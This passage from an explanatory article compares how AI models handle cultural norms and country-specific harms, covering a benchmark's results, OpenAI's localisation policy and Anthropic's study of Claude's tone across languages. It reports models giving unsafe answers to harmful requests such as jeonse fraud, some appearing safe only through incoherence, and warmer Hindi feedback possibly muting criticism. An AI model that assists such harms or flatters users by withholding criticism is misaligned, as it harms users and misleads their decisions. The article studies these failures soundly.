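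The ten international models first received a short request in which the user was about to break the norm. They then received five longer requests in which the same act was a minor detail of some other task. In Türkiye, for example, many people find it disrespectful to throw bread away, and a user might plan to do so without realising this. The score counts how often a model pointed out the problem:

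cultural awareness = relevant answers that point out the norm ÷ all relevant answers

The team also gave the models 450 harmful requests per country. Some involved harms that depend on local institutions, such as fraud based on South Korea's *jeonse* system, in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers. In a check, its grades matched those of native speakers from seven of the countries on 87.6% of the cultural answers and 82.9% of the answers to harmful requests. The table gives results in per cent for five of the international models and the average for all ten.

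| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Pointed out the norm in short requests | Pointed out the norm in longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 92.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 84.9 | 64.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 83.9 | 25.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 69.8 | 13.8 |
| Average of ten | 44.8 | 83.2 | 49.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did almost equally well when the norm was the main subject, but in longer tasks GPT-5.4 pointed it out more than twice as often. Grok had the relevant knowledge but mostly left it out of its answers to the longer tasks. Because the two kinds of task differed in framing as well as length, the drop in performance does not exactly measure the gap between knowing a norm and mentioning it.

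In the longer tasks, the models did worst on taboos about gifts and symbols, warning about them in an average of 31.5% of cases. They did best on legal risks, such as blasphemy and lèse-majesté, at 56.3%, probably because laws appear in more documents. They still failed to warn in over 40% of these legal cases, which could end in arrest.

Every scenario contains a broken norm, so a model that warned users about everything would score very well. The score also gives the same credit for mentioning a norm as for endorsing it. Warning a traveller that "you could go to prison for this joke" would earn as much credit as telling the traveller to show the king some respect.

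### Refusing harm and noticing customs are separate abilities

Across the ten international models, those that gave fewer unsafe answers also tended to notice more norms (a correlation of −0.74). Three openly downloadable models produced most of this pattern. Among the other seven, the correlation was only −0.27, which could easily be chance, but seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong link. The results for individual models are more persuasive evidence that the two abilities differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most norms but answered 43% of the harmful requests unsafely, while Grok 4.20 gave fewer unsafe answers and noticed far fewer norms.

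The comparison of unsafe answers may be somewhat unfair to Google and OpenAI. The team kept only harmful prompts that had worked on earlier models from those two, and the companies' newer models may have the same weaknesses.

Results by country show the same split. In South Korea, the ten models gave unsafe answers to 52.8% of harmful requests, the second-worst result of the ten countries, but they pointed out 59.8% of the local norms, the second-best result. A single safety score for Korean would have hidden this difference.

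On the mixed position, a developer therefore has to build and test the core and the local part separately. Training a model to refuse more does not teach it about chrysanthemums, and a model that knows Korean customs well may still help with *jeonse* fraud. A model can do well on both parts, though, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. This is encouraging given the losses of local knowledge on the transfer-localisation plane, but noticing a custom and refusing a crime may compete less than the abilities plotted there.

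The models gave unsafe answers to 45.3% of requests about harms specific to one country, only slightly more than the 44.2% for harms common to all ten countries. Choi and colleagues caution that they also wrote the requests about common harms with local details, which would narrow the gap. Still, the result fits the Aya experiment, in which training on local and global harms helped with both.

### Models that look safe because they do not understand

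The 27 models built for particular countries show how a low rate of unsafe answers can mislead. Every answer to a harmful request is either unsafe, a proper refusal, or irrelevant or incoherent, so a model can give few unsafe answers without properly refusing many requests. The table gives the share of each kind of answer for three of these models.

| Model | Country | Unsafe | Irrelevant or incoherent | Proper refusal |
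|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 |

CroissantLLM gave almost as few unsafe answers as Claude Opus 4.6, but it mostly failed to engage with the requests. Param2 gave fewer unsafe answers than Sarvam, but it almost never refused properly. Such models offer little protection, because versions that understood the requests better might well answer them.

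Across the 27 models, the shares of unsafe and irrelevant answers had a correlation of −0.81. This is partly arithmetic, because if no model ever refused properly, the two shares would add up to 100% and the correlation would be exactly −1. The individual models are again better evidence. Seven of them gave unsafe answers less than 35% of the time, and four of those gave more irrelevant answers than proper refusals.

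The same models were poor at noticing the customs of their own countries. Most pointed out fewer than 15% of the norms, and several pointed out none. The best was South Korea's EXAONE at 30.0%, half the average of the international models on the Korean tasks. Many of these models are small, and larger ones did better, so size explains some of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that training a model on more text in a community's language is not enough to teach it the community's norms.

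Knowledge of customs is not tied to the local language either. In a comparison of seven countries, the international models identified almost exactly as many norms with English prompts as with prompts in the local language. English did slightly better for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and the local language did slightly better for Spain, France and Germany. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because much of the commentary on non-European customs is in English, but the differences were at most about 6 points, so this explanation is only a guess.

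### What OpenAI allows to vary

Choi and colleagues' test covers knowing and mentioning. Compliance and endorsement are largely matters of policy. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's policy on adapting its models for particular countries. Localisation may change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires something to be left out, ChatGPT will tell the user in each answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It will also identify anything it has added.

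The policy builds on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The *Model Spec* includes fixed "red-line principles" that apply to every use. For instance, nobody may use the models for terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life.

Other rules have different levels of authority. Neither users nor developers who build on the models can override rules at the highest level. Tone and style are at the lowest level, and context alone can change them. The rule that a model should take an objective point of view is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A request in Hindi is not an explicit instruction to be less objective. Under this policy,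 writing in Hindi may change how ChatGPT phrases an answer but not which facts it gives.

These rules describe a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025, but its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to localisation or objectivity in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

Two of the document's examples show how a model should treat local norms. When a user asks about the *jirga*, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the model should explain why people value it and mention that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights. It should not say that modern courts ought to replace the jirga. In terms of the four responses, the model knows and mentions the norm but neither endorses nor condemns it. When a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the massacre of 1989 and mention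 China's censorship of the subject without complying with it.

OpenAI generally wants its models to answer moral questions by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, which the models should clearly call wrong. OpenAI gives euthanasia as an example of a question on which the models should stay neutral, but many cases are less clear, such as detention without charge in an emergency.

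### Where the policy is hard to apply

The word "substance" needs interpretation. A model has to give users in Spain and the United States different emergency numbers. OpenAI wants its models to tailor crisis contacts to the user's location, so it almost certainly does not mean to forbid this. A sensible interpretation is that the facts a model selects may depend on where the user is, but its answer to a fully stated question must not. "What is the emergency number in Spain?" should get the same answer in Spanish, English and Thai.

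Choosing which facts to present can also distort. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. Every curriculum covers some events at length and leaves out others, so even this mild adaptation affects which facts students encounter. The test should be whether a student who asks about an omitted event still gets a full answer.

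The exception for legal compliance is more serious. Localisation in ChatGPT may not override any rule above the lowest level "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a law banned criticism of a monarch, ChatGPT could leave the criticism out and tell the Thai student that it had done so. This solves the problem of silent compliance, since the student would know to look elsewhere, but the student still would not get the arguments from ChatGPT. If a law banned information about an opposition party before an election, compliance might break the red line on civic participation. OpenAI would have to decide whether a disclosed omission "erodes" participation, because the published rules do not settle this.

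The promises about objectivity, disclosure and localisation also apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other developers to follow them but does not require it. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that users may not know about the instruction. A broadcaster could similarly build a chatbot that presents one government's view. The red lines and OpenAI's usage policies would still apply, but the line between tone and substance would not be fully protected.

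Finally, the fixed part of the policy also contains values. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own decisions. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner, and the recommended answer begins by saying that only the user can decide. The same principle rules out answering the question about the new job with a plain "obey your parents" in any language. Many people in Korea and California would welcome that, but someone who thinks a family should make such decisions together could fairly object that the policy already favours individual choice.

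### Warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in Russian

Whether tone and substance can be separated depends on what models do in practice. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's July 2026 study of 309,815 real conversations with Claude about subjective tasks. The sample was divided evenly between three models and the 20 languages that people use most on Claude's website.

For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values its answer expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and summarised them in four scales, which they call axes:

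- deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk
- warmth or rigour: encouraging the user, or insisting on accuracy
- depth or brevity: explaining fully, or doing only what the user asked
- candour or execution: being open about uncertainty, or delivering a polished result

The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so the differences between languages are unlikely to arise only because, say, Hindi speakers ask for more emotional support or write more warmly. This assumes that the labels captured these things well.

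Claude varied most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and praised users' ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential and brief in Arabic, most cautious and thorough in English, and most candid about its own mistakes in Dutch.

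These are leanings rather than separate personalities. According to the news site The Decoder, the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. Language accounts for only part of that 15%. Anthropic describes the differences between its models as small compared with those between conversations. The warmest model, Sonnet 4.6, was 0.17 standard deviations warmer than average. If the scores follow a bell curve, its typical conversation was warmer than about 57% of all conversations.

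The labels are also open to some doubt because Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, which means a Claude model was evaluating Claude models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for bias between languages but could not fully rule it out. If Sonnet 4.6 detects encouragement more readily in Hindi than in Russian, some of the difference could come from the labelling.

### The same business plan in two languages

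Anthropic illustrates the differences with two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who may come away with different impressions of how good it is. A rule like OpenAI's would allow this only if the feedback differed in tone and not in substance.

An answer's position on the scale between warmth and rigour does not show whether it added encouragement or left out criticism. Suppose, to simplify, that the score is the number of warm values in an answer minus the number of rigorous ones. An answer with four warm values and two rigorous ones scores 2, and so does an answer with two warm values and no rigorous ones. The first may contain every criticism the user needs, along with some encouragement, while the second may have left the criticism out.

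To find out, a researcher could give a model the same plan in both languages, count the serious flaws it names, and ask native speakers to read the answers and estimate the plan's chance of success. The numbers below are invented.

| Flaws named in Hindi | Flaws named in Russian | Readers' estimate in Hindi | Readers' estimate in Russian | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 30% | 30% | Tone only |
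| 4 | 4 | 50% | 30% | Tone, which changes the message |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 30% | Substance |

A rule that separates tone from substance is hard to apply when both answers name the same flaws in a plan but leave readers with different estimates of how good it is. Here, the Hindi reader is more likely to invest in a bad plan. If the rule exists to protect people's ability to make informed decisions, this case should count as a failure.

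Identical wording, translated literally, can also create a difference in substance. "This section could use a little more work" may be serious criticism where people usually criticise indirectly and a minor remark where they are blunt. To leave both readers with an estimate of 30%, a model may have to use gentler words in one language than in the other. This is a good reason to let tone vary, but it justifies only as much warmth as readers need to understand the criticism correctly.

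Anthropic did not run this kind of test, and the conversations in its study were not translations of one another. Plans for a corner shop and a software company could both count as business advice, and the controls would not show whether one plan was better. The study establishes a pattern that deserves such a test, but it does not show that Hindi speakers receive less accurate feedback.

### What Anthropic leaves undecided

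Anthropic considers several possible causes of the differences between languages. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more training data, and some languages have much more than others. The kind of text also differs, so Claude may be more formal and exacting in a language if professional writing makes up more of its data. Or Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language.

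The results fit more than one of these explanations. English and Russian both have far more text online than Hindi and Arabic, so the amount of data could explain the pattern about as well as manners could. Anthropic could look at languages for which the two explanations predict different results, such as a language with little text online whose speakers value blunt criticism. It could also train small models on equal amounts of text in each language and see whether the difference in warmth remains.

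Anthropic did not choose these differences. Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, lists values such as warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary between languages. The study did not measure how the differences affect users, but Anthropic suggests asking them about their wellbeing, trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions.

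Researchers would need to check what users understood from an answer as well as whether they liked it. Someone with a weak business plan may well prefer the warmer review, in Hindi or in Russian, and still lose money because of it. If Hindi speakers preferred the warmer review and understood the plan's flaws just as well, there would be little reason to make Claude's Hindi sound more like its Russian.
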